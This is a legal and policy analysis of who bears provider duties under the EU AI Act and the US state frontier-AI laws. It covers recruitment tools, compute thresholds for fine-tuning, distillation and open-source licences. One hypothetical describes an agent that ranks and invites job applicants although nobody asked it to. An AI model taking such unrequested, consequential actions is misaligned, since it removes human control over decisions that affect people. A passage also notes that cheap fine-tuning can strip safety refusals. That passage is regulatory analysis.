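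Paragraph 12 moves the AI Act some way towards the American test, because what a system can do now counts alongside what its provider has written. It does not settle what follows if a vendor merely knows about a use. The US regulation partly answers that question. Since 2021, a firm's knowledge that health professionals use an authorised device for an unapproved purpose has not been enough, on its own, to show that the firm intends that purpose. A similar rule for AI would protect a vendor that learns from its logs that some customers compare CVs, but it should not protect one that then builds a button for the comparison.

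### The claim that software only assists

A vendor can accept that its product is for recruitment and argue that the product does too little to be high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system if its provider intends it to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
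- prepare for an assessment.

If the exemption applies, it removes the Act's high-risk duties for that system from both the provider and the deployer instead of moving them to another firm. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that many organisations have looked to the exemption as a possible way out of the high-risk category.

The European Commission interprets the exemption narrowly in its draft. A provider cannot rely on a general argument that its system is harmless, because there is no test of risk apart from the four conditions. For the same reason, a system that meets one condition can be exempt even if some risk remains.

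The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as performance at work. A tool that scores applicants from their CVs does this. Its vendor therefore cannot rely on the exemption by claiming that the tool only assists recruiters, even if the tool meets one of the four conditions.

The Commission's examples show how a small difference in function can change the result.

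| Task | Exempt | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Job descriptions | Drafts the text from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has defined | Decides which qualifications the job requires |
| CVs | Organises their contents in a searchable database | Scores how well each candidate fits |
| Background checks | Confirms an accreditation in an official register | Combines records into a risk score for each applicant |
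| Audits of hiring | Looks for inconsistencies in anonymised past decisions | Also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics |

Adding a human reviewer does not by itself create an exemption. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if having it exempted them. The law firm Freshfields notes that the degree of human involvement can still support an argument that a system performs only a limited or preparatory function. For that argument to hold, the system's function must actually be limited, whatever the reviewer does afterwards.

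A vendor might try to meet the second condition by making recruiters enter a provisional ranking before the software shows its own, then claim that the software only improves a completed human activity. Under the draft, an improvement may refine or verify the human result, but may not produce a materially different one or change the position of the people affected. If the software moves a candidate from fourth place to thirtieth, it has replaced the recruiter's judgement despite the provisional ranking.

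Human review by the employer can also be nominal. In the Commission's example of background checks, a person formally reviews the results, but employers may exclude applicants labeled "high risk" before anyone opens their files. An authority could check whether reviewers see the applications at the bottom of the list, how long they spend on each one, and how often they depart from the ranking. The last measure is hard to interpret alone, since reviewers may agree with a tool because it is accurate or because they have stopped checking.

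The vendor might reply that it told recruiters to read every CV and cannot police whether they do. That defence is reasonable if the product makes reading every CV practical, but much less convincing if the vendor advertises that one recruiter can handle two thousand applications in a morning.

The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. According to the draft, the provider must document its reasons before the system goes on the market, explain why the system does not profile people, and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can review the decision and penalize the provider if it misclassified the system to circumvent the rules. Horion regards self-assessment as the legislature's deliberate choice to limit administrative burdens, not a loophole.

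However, a provider has to document and register an exemption only if it accepts that its system falls within Annex III. A vendor that claims its assistant has no recruitment purpose does not have to register it under this rule, so authorities have less to check than if the vendor had claimed an exemption.

### Staff who use a general assistant for hiring

The case of HR employees who use a company-wide assistant to summarise and compare CVs is difficult partly because nobody decided to introduce a recruitment tool. Schnurr describes a similar problem at a university, where lecturers use an assistant to write exam questions and sample solutions, then mark students' answers by hand against those solutions. A general-purpose system usually has no initial conformity assessment to show the limits of its original purpose.

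Under the draft guidelines, hiring is part of the assistant's intended purpose if the vendor's materials promote the assistant for hiring. The employer is then a deployer, even if its staff use the assistant to rank every applicant. The employer can become a provider through its own conduct only if the vendor effectively excluded recruitment from the intended purpose.

In that situation, a single recruiter who asks for a summary of one CV has hardly changed the system's purpose. But if managers circulate a prompt for comparing candidates, or buy licences so that the recruitment team can shortlist faster, the company has adopted the use as its own. A written ban should not protect the company if managers know that recruiters ignore it and assign work on that basis. This would hold employers to the standard that paragraph 12 sets for vendors.

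A workable threshold between these cases might be whether recruiters use the assistant to compare candidates systematically when deciding whom to interview. This would exclude occasional help with reading a document but include the use that most resembles a CV-ranking tool. The Act does not state such a threshold, so an employer that wants certainty before the guidelines arrive would have to avoid using the assistant for shortlisting at all.

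### An agent that begins to assess people

An AI agent can plan a series of steps and use other software to carry them out. Suppose a warehouse manager tells an agent to fill five vacancies by Monday. The agent finds the applications in a shared mailbox, ranks them and sends interview invitations. The manager never asked for a ranking, and the vendor never described the agent as a recruitment tool.

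Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to a system whose effective purpose emerges from its own behaviour. The provision applies to a firm that modifies the intended purpose, and here it is hard to identify one that did. The ranking might count as reasonably foreseeable misuse, because the definition of such misuse includes interactions between systems. In that case, applicants would have gone through automated selection without any firm owing them the duties of a high-risk provider.

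The Commission's draft rule treats connected modules as one system, and this extends to agents with linked actions. But the rule applies only if those actions serve an intended high-risk purpose, so it does not resolve cases where the intended purpose is in doubt.

There are good arguments for holding the vendor responsible first. If it sells the agent as able to complete any office task, ranking applicants is feasible and foreseeable, and paragraph 12 would make that part of the intended purpose. The vendor can also test how the agent behaves when it encounters job applications. But the employer chose the objective and gave the agent access to the mailbox. The employer's responsibility grows once it learns what the agent has done and lets the agent continue, because the use is then deliberate.

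Other firms may be involved without knowing it. If the agent searches the web for each applicant's name, the search engine becomes an input to the ranking, and its operator might owe the provider a written agreement under Article 25(4). Schnurr points out that this agreement would be very hard to obtain because the connection arises only while the agent is running. Offering the search engine free of charge does not exempt the operator, because the exemption is for free and open-source licences.

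A vendor could avoid much of this uncertainty by making the agent ask permission before it evaluates a person for a job, a loan or a university place. If the manager refuses, the agent can forward the applications to a recruiter without ranking them. If the manager agrees, someone at the company has chosen the high-risk use, and Article 25(1)(c) can apply as usual, provided the vendor had actually excluded that use.

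## Model provider or downstream modifier

A firm that builds on a general-purpose AI model may owe duties for the system it sells, for the model inside that system, or for both. An integrator that turns a licensed model into a CV-ranking tool is the provider of a high-risk system even if it does not change the model. It becomes a model provider as well only if it changes the model enough, which the European Commission measures mainly by how much computation the change required.

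### What a model provider owes

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps used to train it, exceeds 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This criterion is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if it exceeds the compute threshold, while a model trained with less compute is general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of tasks.

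Article 53 sets the basic duties of the developer whose model is behind the hiring tool. The developer must document the model, inform firms that build on it, have a copyright policy and summarize the training content. It must give the documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request. An open-source release can remove the duties to document the model and inform other firms. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which are the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

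A provider can dispute this classification, for example by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It cannot rely on its own safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing a risk that still exists.

The Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

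Under the guidelines, everything a provider does to a model after the large initial training run is part of the same model's life, so a provider cannot escape its duties by renaming an update. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Because this grace period covers a model's whole life, a developer may want to present a new release as an update to an old model.

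### The one-third line

The AI Act does not specify when a firm that changes another firm's model becomes a provider. One of its explanatory notes says only that developers may turn a model into a new one by modifying it or fine-tuning it, which means training it further on additional data. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) cites this ambiguity as one reason the Commission had to issue guidelines.

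The Commission's basic test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats using more than a third as much compute for the modification as for training the original model as an indication of such a change.

For an original model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. A firm that fine-tunes the model with 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the threshold, remains a downstream modifier without a model provider's duties. A firm that uses 1.2 × 10^25 operations becomes the provider of the modified model. Because the original model carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the new provider must also comply with Article 55.

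The threshold of one-third of the original compute is higher than it may sound. For many language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) multiplied by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so using a third of the compute means training on about a third as much text. If the developer trained the model in the example on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would need 5 trillion to reach the threshold. The 10^23 fine-tune would use about 50 billion, and few companies have even that much text of their own.

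Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original developer used. If they also cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed figure.

| What the modifier knows about the original model | Line for the modification |
|---|---|
| It took 3 × 10^25 operations | 10^25 |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10^22 |

A firm that used 5 × 10^24 operations to modify a model would therefore not become a provider if it knew the original model's compute, but would become one if it did not. A developer that keeps its compute secret can thus give its customers duties they would not otherwise have.

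A firm near the line has an incentive to choose a high estimate of the original compute. The guidelines accept estimates within a margin of 30%. An estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 for the model in the example would be within that margin and raise the line to 1.2 × 10^25. However, the firm must use its best judgement and document its assumptions. An authority could ask whether it used the same assumptions when it had no reason to want a high figure.

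A modifier that becomes a provider can limit its documentation to the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary to the data it added. The guidelines do not repeat this limit for the systemic-risk duties, where it would be hard to apply because a firm must test the whole modified model to find out whether its change made the model more dangerous. The original developer remains the provider of the original model, whereas the first provider of a high-risk system stops being the provider of that system when another firm substantially modifies it.

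The guidelines do not bind firms or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. As of early December 2026, it does not seem to have revised them. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

### Safeguards that a cheap fine-tune removes

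Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as for help making a weapon. Anyone who can fine-tune a model freely may be able to undo this training with little compute, far less than the 10^23 operations in the example. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists this as a disadvantage of thresholds based on the compute used to modify a model. It adds that firms can game such a threshold by stopping just below it or by designing the training to need less compute.

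It is unclear whether a firm that strips out safeguards in this way becomes a provider. The Commission's basic test suggests that it can, because a significant change in systemic risk is enough and the compute figure is only an indication. If a model that refused to help with weapons now gives detailed instructions, its risk has changed regardless of how much compute the firm used.

But the guidelines expressly allow exceptions to their definition of a general-purpose model, and they include no such provision for modifiers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also presents the one-third figure as the specific condition for becoming a provider. A firm that relied on that page would have a good argument against a fine.

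If the modifier is not a provider, safety depends more on the original developer. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change systemic risk. This implies that the provider can be expected to foresee the effects of smaller ones, and the removal of safeguards is among the most predictable. Before publishing the weights (the model's trained parameters), the provider of a model with systemic risk should therefore test how easily others can remove its safeguards, because it cannot recall copies once others have downloaded them.

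A developer has more control if customers fine-tune the model through the developer's own online service, because it keeps the weights and can screen the training data and test the result. Under the guidelines, control over the weights may be a factor in deciding who made the modification, so the original provider may be responsible for a change that a customer ordered.

The modifier must also follow rules that don't depend on compute. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, bans AI systems intended to generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban extends to systems that foreseeably produce such images because they lack adequate safeguards. A firm that strips the filters from an image model and offers the result as an app can breach this ban, however little compute it used. If the firm only uploads the altered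 weights, it can argue that it supplied a model and that the ban covers only systems.

### Distillation and repeated small changes

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. Under the guidelines, the student's developer does not have to count the compute used to train the teacher, but it must count the compute used to generate any teacher outputs that are not publicly accessible, including those it later discards.

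For example, a developer might use a teacher model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, then spend 10^24 on generating private training data and 4 × 10^24 on training the student model. The total of 5 × 10^24, which excludes the teacher's training, is half the threshold for the presumption of systemic risk. If the developer published the data, it could also exclude the compute used to generate the data.

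Distillation does not remove all of the developer's duties. The student has its own weights and its training took more than 10^23 operations, so its developer is best seen as the provider of a new general-purpose model, with the duties in Article 53. If distillation were instead treated as a modification of the teacher, the developer would have no duties, because it used less than a third of the teacher's compute. That would be an odd result for a firm that has trained a large model and sells it under its own name. The Commission can also designate the student as a model with systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, whatever its compute.

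The position is less clear when a developer distils its own flagship model. The guidelines name distillation as a way for a provider to develop a model further, which suggests that the distilled model, or student, is part of the flagship's lifecycle and inherits its duties. But the rule that excludes the teacher's compute applies even when teacher and student count as the same model.

The guidelines have no rule for adding up successive changes. If a firm fine-tunes the model in the example three times, using 4 × 10^24 operations each time, it uses 1.2 × 10^25 in total, but no single round crosses the threshold. The AI Office should add the rounds together, because the threshold exists to capture training that is likely to change a model significantly, and splitting that training into rounds makes little difference to the result. Adding changes together is harder when three unrelated firms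 each make one, because no single firm has done enough to become a provider, and the third may not know what the other two did.

Another gap appears just below the threshold for systemic risk. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that fine-tuning compute likely counts towards the 10^25 operations. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and a customer adds 2 × 10^24 by fine-tuning it. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the modified model should be presumed to carry systemic risk. But on these figures neither company has to notify the Commission, because the developer's own model remains below the threshold and the customer used less than a third of the original compute, too little to make it a provider by that measure.

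Firms can also change how a model behaves without training it. Yew and colleagues expect some deployers of high-risk systems to steer the model with text prompts instead of fine-tuning it, so they can deny having made a substantial modification even if the effect is the same. This tactic would work even better under a threshold that counts only training compute.

### The case for sparing small modifiers

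The Commission deliberately set a high threshold. It acknowledged that few modifications would currently reach it, but expected more to do so as firms use more compute to modify models. In its FAQ, the Commission defends the threshold as a balance between innovation and regulation.

There is a good case for not treating ordinary downstream modifiers as model providers. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters has hardly created a new general-purpose model. It cannot describe the original training data, and the developer is better placed to document the model. If the hospital had to write technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public data summary, it might use the model unmodified, even if fine-tuning would make it more accurate. The AI Office would also have to supervise thousands more providers, most of whose changes would matter only within their own organisation.

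The hospital can still owe other duties. If it uses the model to prioritise emergency patients, it may be the provider or deployer of a high-risk system, regardless of how much compute it used.

But compute measures the effort behind a modification better than the danger it creates. The Commission could spare the hospital and still state in its guidelines that deliberately removing safeguards can count as a significant change in systemic risk, even below the one-third compute threshold. It would have to distinguish this from harmless changes to a model's refusals, such as teaching a medical model to answer questions about drug doses. Exempting modifiers by company size would not solve the problem, since a very small firm can also remove safeguards.

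### Frontier developers in California and New York

American state laws assign the role differently. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person that has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

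Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing that risk, summarise their risk assessments, and regularly report to the state on risks from using their models internally.

The governor signed the final amendment to New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the law will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses almost the same definitions as California's law.

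| Question | EU guidelines | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line for the most advanced models | 10^25, as a presumption | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Does a developer's later fine-tuning count? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does a teacher model's compute count? | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| Do affiliates count? | Not stated | For revenue | For revenue |
| Revenue line for the heavier duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |

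In both states, the 10^26 operations include the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that the developer applies. A developer therefore cannot stay below the threshold by splitting its work into several rounds.

A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model with little compute is probably outside both laws, even if it removes the model's safeguards. If it downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adds 10^23, the result is arguably still a frontier model, because the total includes the original training. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that "the person has used", and this firm has used only the 10^23 operations it added.

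An earlier version of New York's bill also counted a model as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The New York State Senate later replaced that version. Since the amendment, a developer has a good argument that the law does not cover a distilled model that stays below 10^26 operations.

The revenue threshold spares start-ups from the heavier duties. In New York, it replaced a definition based on compute, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes. A laboratory with billions from investors but little revenue can therefore train a frontier model and remain in the lighter tier. The California legislature recognised this risk in its law, noting that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and require further legislation.

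Counting affiliates' revenue stops a rich company from avoiding safety obligations by putting its laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is under its control, or shares the same controlling owner. A large investor's revenue does not count if the investor has no control over the developer.

Neither California's law nor New York's expressly adds up affiliates' compute. Two subsidiaries might each use 9 × 10^25 operations on the same model, one for the initial training and the other for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Each could claim to have stayed below 10^26. This argument is weaker in New York, where a "person" includes a group acting in concert. In California, an authority would do better to pursue the parent company by arguing that it initiated the training.

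New York also requires large frontier developers to file a statement naming their main owners and to renew it when a frontier model changes owners. This makes transfers between companies easier to see. But the law preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else is responsible for a harm.

### Model and system in separate companies

In the EU, how a corporate group divides its work can also affect which authority supervises it. The AI Office alone supervises model providers, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. Under the original AI Act, the AI Office also monitored systems whose provider had developed the underlying model. A developer could therefore apparently change who supervised its chat assistant by moving the assistant into a separate subsidiary.

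The Digital Omnibus closed that route. Under the new Article 75(1), the AI Office alone supervises systems built on a general-purpose model if the model and the system come from the same provider or from providers in the same undertaking, which in EU competition law is an economic unit that can include several companies. The AI Office is also responsible for systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. These rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

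| Arrangement | Likely supervisor of the system |
|---|---|
| One company develops the model and the assistant | AI Office |
| The developer moves the assistant into a wholly owned subsidiary | AI Office |
| An independent firm licenses the model and builds a system | National authority |
| That firm modifies the model beyond the one-third line | AI Office, as it is now the provider of both |
| An independent firm's system is built into a very large online platform | AI Office |

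The Omnibus makes exceptions for systems in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for certain systems provided by financial institutions, police and border authorities, but not for recruitment. The AI Office therefore supervises a model developer that sells its own CV-ranking tool, while a national authority supervises an unrelated employer that uses the tool. If the national authority suspects the developer of an infringement, it must ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has four months to reply.

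Most of the difficult cases will involve companies that are neither independent nor wholly owned. A model developer might hold 40% of the company that builds the assistant, appoint some of its directors and give it an exclusive licence. Whether the two companies form one undertaking depends on how much influence the developer really has over the other's conduct. An authority should look at who approves the product's design and release as well as the shareholdings.

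A genuine sale to an independent company changes the supervisor, but the duties attached to the model and the system stay the same. A group would gain only if it expected the national authority to be slower or less expert. It would also escape the AI Office's new powers over systems, which include on-site inspections and penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day that a firm fails to comply with certain orders. But no single authority would then supervise both the model and the system, so a fault caused by their interaction may be harder to trace.

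The procedure for investigating model providers is still being settled. The Commission published draft rules in March 2026. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) notes that the proposed access powers are broad and that firms' rights of defence are tightly structured.

A separate draft of 12 October covers systems under the AI Office's supervision. Rijo (2026) explains in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, up to a limit of ten years. Firms under investigation could access the file only through outside advisers. The draft takes its scope from Article 75(1) and names no companies.

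The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports these rules on file access and time limits. But the institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, wants equal treatment of the parties over procedural time limits and stronger protection for third parties that give the Commission information. This protection matters when a group disputes who developed a system, because the best evidence may come from a contractor or customer that depends on the group for its model and could lose access if the group learned that it had spoken to the Commission.

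## Open-source release and staying off the market

A developer can reduce its duties as a model provider by releasing the model for free under an open-source licence. It can also try to avoid becoming a provider by excluding the EU, limiting the model to research, or using it only inside the company.

The AI Act has no separate role for an open-source distributor. A company that develops a model and publishes it under its own name is the provider even if it charges nothing. Releasing the model as open source only reduces the company's duties. An open-weight release, which lets anyone download the model's parameters, does not qualify by itself, because an open-source licence must also let people freely use, study, change and share the model.

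### What the exemptions waive

Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, involve a banned practice or fall under the transparency rules in Article 50, such as those for chatbots and deepfakes. The exemption therefore covers an open-source spam filter but not a vendor's open-source CV-ranking tool, which is high-risk. A hobbyist who publishes such a tool may still have no obligations, because a system is placed on the market only if it is supplied as part of a commercial activity.

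For general-purpose models, Articles 53(2) and 54(6) waive three duties, but only if the model does not carry systemic risk.

| Duty of the model provider | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Waived | Applies |
| Inform firms that build on the model | Waived | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Waived | Applies |
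| Have a copyright policy | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Does not arise | Applies |

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission justifies the waiver on the grounds that public weights and public information about the model's architecture and use provide transparency. It says the requirements for a copyright policy and a summary of the training data still apply because an open release may reveal little about that data.

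This reasoning covers only part of what the Act waives. The technical documentation includes the developer's testing process and evaluation results. An integrator can run its own tests on a downloaded model, but it cannot work out from the weights which tests the developer ran or what went wrong in them.

The exemption in Article 25(4), on written agreements with suppliers, is narrower. It covers free and open-source tools and components "other than general-purpose AI models". If a CV-ranking tool contains an open-source language model and an open-source program that reads PDF files, only the language model's developer has to make a written agreement with the integrator. That developer may not know the integrator exists, since anyone can download the model without contacting its developer.

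### The licence and the price

To qualify, a licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The developer may require users to credit it, or to share modified versions on comparable terms. It may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly target particular users. The Commission's examples of terms that disqualify a licence are:

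- a limit to non-commercial or research use
- a ban on redistribution
- a requirement for an extra licence above a certain number of users
- a requirement for a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

The developer also must not monetise the model. Charging for commercial use counts as monetisation, as does hosting the model only on the developer's own website and showing advertisements there. Collecting personal data as a condition of access also counts, unless the data serve only the model's security, so a developer whose download form feeds a marketing list would lose the exemption. Optional paid support is allowed. A cloud company can therefore publish a model, earn money by hosting it and remain exempt, provided that customers are free to run the model elsewhere.

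Meta's Llama 4 fails the licence test because its licence caps monthly active users, and the Commission lists user caps among the disqualifying terms. The cap is 700 million, according to the licence comparison in rgb.ir's *Mistral Large 3*. Few companies have that many users, but the test concerns the rights the licence grants, regardless of how many firms lose them.

Some Chinese models meet the licence condition for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. According to a survey of model licences by IntuitionLabs, GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6 and the largest Qwen3 models are released under the unmodified MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, two standard open-source licences that don't limit the number of users. The exemption then applies only if the model does not carry systemic risk. Alibaba trained its largest Qwen3 model, which uses 22 billion parameters for each token, on about 36 trillion tokens. At six operations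 per parameter per token, this comes to about 4.8 × 10^24 operations, roughly half the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, although later training and synthetic data would add to the total.

Other Chinese developers impose conditions. Moonshot requires a separate agreement for its Kimi K3 model once a company's group revenue reaches $20 million, according to Cornelißen's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) on the German site KIberblick. This resembles the Commission's example of charging for use above a certain scale.

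The French company Mistral has moved in the same direction. It released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025, but published the weights of Large 4 under a modified MIT licence on 29 October 2026. Cornelißen explains that a company needs a separate licence for any commercial use of Large 4 if it or an affiliate sells access to hosted models. Firms that build the model into a fixed feature of their own software do not need one. The licence is generous for most businesses, but it does not qualify because it requires a separate commercial licence for one line of business.

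| Model | Main condition | Does the licence qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Ceiling of 700 million monthly users | No |
| GLM-4.6, largest Qwen3 | None beyond a standard licence | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | Separate agreement from $20 million in group revenue | No |
| Mistral Large 3 | None beyond a standard licence | Yes |
| Mistral Large 4 | Separate licence for firms that sell model hosting | No |

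Mistral would probably owe every duty in the first table even if it released Large 4 under Apache 2.0. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and Large 4 probably exceeded that. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the company trained the model on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips for about two months. The Commission lets providers estimate compute from the number of chips, their running time and their speed. Two months is about 5.2 million seconds, so the chips ran for about 2.1 × 10^10 chip-seconds. To stay below the threshold, each chip would have had to average less than 4.8 × 10^14 operations per second, about a fifth of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. Large training runs usually average more than that.

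Critics of "open-washing" apply a stricter standard than the Act. When Mistral released Large 3, Liesenfeld (2025) objected on the European Open Source AI Index website that the company had published the weights but withheld the training data, making proper evaluation and compliance testing impossible. Withholding the data is a problem for an integrator that wants to find the source of a bias. But a developer can keep the data secret and still qualify for the Act's exemption.

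### Declaring that a model is not for the EU

Yew and colleagues list staying off the EU market as one way a firm might leave the Act's scope. This is difficult for AI systems, because the Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used there. A company in Texas that uses AI to rank applicants for an employer in Lyon is covered wherever its servers are. A model provider's duties depend instead on whether someone has placed the model on the EU market.

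Suppose a Californian developer licenses a model to a Canadian company, which builds it into an assistant and sells the assistant in Spain. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the model enters the EU market together with the assistant, and the developer is the model's provider even though it has no European customers. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, including integration into systems meant for the EU, the Canadian company is the provider of both the model and the system. This is true even if it has not changed the model, so the one-third compute threshold for modifiers is irrelevant.

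The Canadian company would have to document training it did not carry out and summarise data it has never seen. The guidelines do not narrow these duties for an integrator as they do for a downstream modifier, and they do not require the developer to help. In practice the company could not comply without the developer's cooperation, so its safest course is to keep the assistant out of Europe. This is fair if the company ignored a clear exclusion, since the developer had given up the income from the European market.

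An exclusion is less convincing if the developer gives up very little. Meta's multimodal Llama 4 models, which process images as well as text, are an example. According to IntuitionLabs, Meta does not license them to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there, but it makes an exception for end users of products that contain the models. An American company can therefore build Llama 4 into an assistant and offer the assistant to people in Spain.

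The guidelines require a developer to exclude the European market, but these terms exclude only European licensees. The exception for end users only makes sense if products containing the model will reach the EU. Meta would have trouble showing that it had unequivocally excluded such products, so under the guidelines it probably remains the model's provider when an American integrator sells such a product in Spain.

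A German firm that downloads the model in breach of the licence is in a different position, because Meta has expressly excluded it. But under the guidelines, the exclusion rule applies to models that a developer first supplies outside the EU, and uploading a model for direct download on the EU market counts as placing it on that market. If European users could download the files, an authority could argue that the model was already on the EU market and that Meta was its provider. The guidelines do not specify whether a developer must also block European downloads. An authority should ask for evidence of such a block, and for records of what the developer did when it learned of European users.

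### Platforms that host other firms' models

Many developers publish their weights on a platform such as Hugging Face, where Mistral put Large 4. If a company uploads a model it developed to another company's repository, the European Commission's guidelines treat the developer as the provider. They do not assign the host any duties.

The Act's other roles do not fit a model host well either. The Act defines importers and distributors by reference to AI systems, so a platform that offers a finished CV-ranking application might be a distributor, while one that offers only a model's weights has no obvious role. The EU's Digital Services Act may fill part of the gap because it requires hosts to deal with notices about illegal content, but this helps only after someone has reported a problem.

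Some hosts also run the model on their own computers and sell access to it, as cloud companies do. NVIDIA states on its page for Mistral Large 3, *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, that it neither owns nor developed the model, although customers use it under NVIDIA's terms. The disclaimer is consistent with the Act, under which a provider must have developed the model or had it developed. It does little harm here because Mistral had already placed the model on the market and is its provider.

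The position is worse if the developer has excluded the EU and a host offers the model to European customers anyway. The exclusion relieves the developer of the provider role, which the guidelines pass to a firm that integrates the model into a system. A host that only sells access to the model has arguably not integrated it. The role might then fall on each European customer that builds something with the model, although the host brought it into the EU and is the only firm that can see all the customers. The Commission could close this gap by treating the first company to supply an excluded model in the EU as its provider, but it would have to reconcile that with the requirement that a provider develops the model.

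### Research and previews

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university that builds a CV-ranking tool to study discrimination can rely on this exemption. If the university's personnel office then uses the tool to choose staff, research is no longer the sole purpose.

Commercial laboratories also do research, so a firm might apply the research label to a model that earns money. Yew and colleagues point to American patent law, where courts allow some experimental use of another person's invention. Several defendants tried and failed to use this defence for activities that increased their revenue. The word "sole" in Article 2(6) should lead European courts to the same result.

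Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. A vendor can therefore try out a ranking tool on invented CVs without taking on the Act's duties. The exemption does not cover a pilot in which an employer uses the scores to reject real applicants, even if both companies call it a test.

Developers might say the same about a preview. On 6 October 2026, Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 through an API, which lets other firms' software use the model. Three days later, Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) found that the company's documentation listed the weights and the licence as "Coming soon". Mistral released the weights 23 days after the preview began.

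Under the guidelines, a developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU through an API. Mistral's duties therefore began with the preview. Mistral would have a weak case for calling the preview only a test, because anyone could sign up and, as Cornelißen reports, the model already had a list price. Mistral could not have used the open-source exemption in those weeks under any licence, because the weights were not yet public.

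A private preview for a few chosen customers is harder to classify. Supplying the model to a single firm for use in its business can count as placing it on the market, even if it is supplied for free. But if a security company tests the model under contract and only reports what it finds, the developer has a good argument that this is still pre-release testing.

Mistral planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity specialists and government authorities before publishing its model's weights, according to Franzen. A developer can switch off an API if testers find something dangerous, but it loses that option once the weights are public. The law should therefore not make releasing a model in stages more burdensome than publishing the weights immediately.

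### Models that stay inside the company

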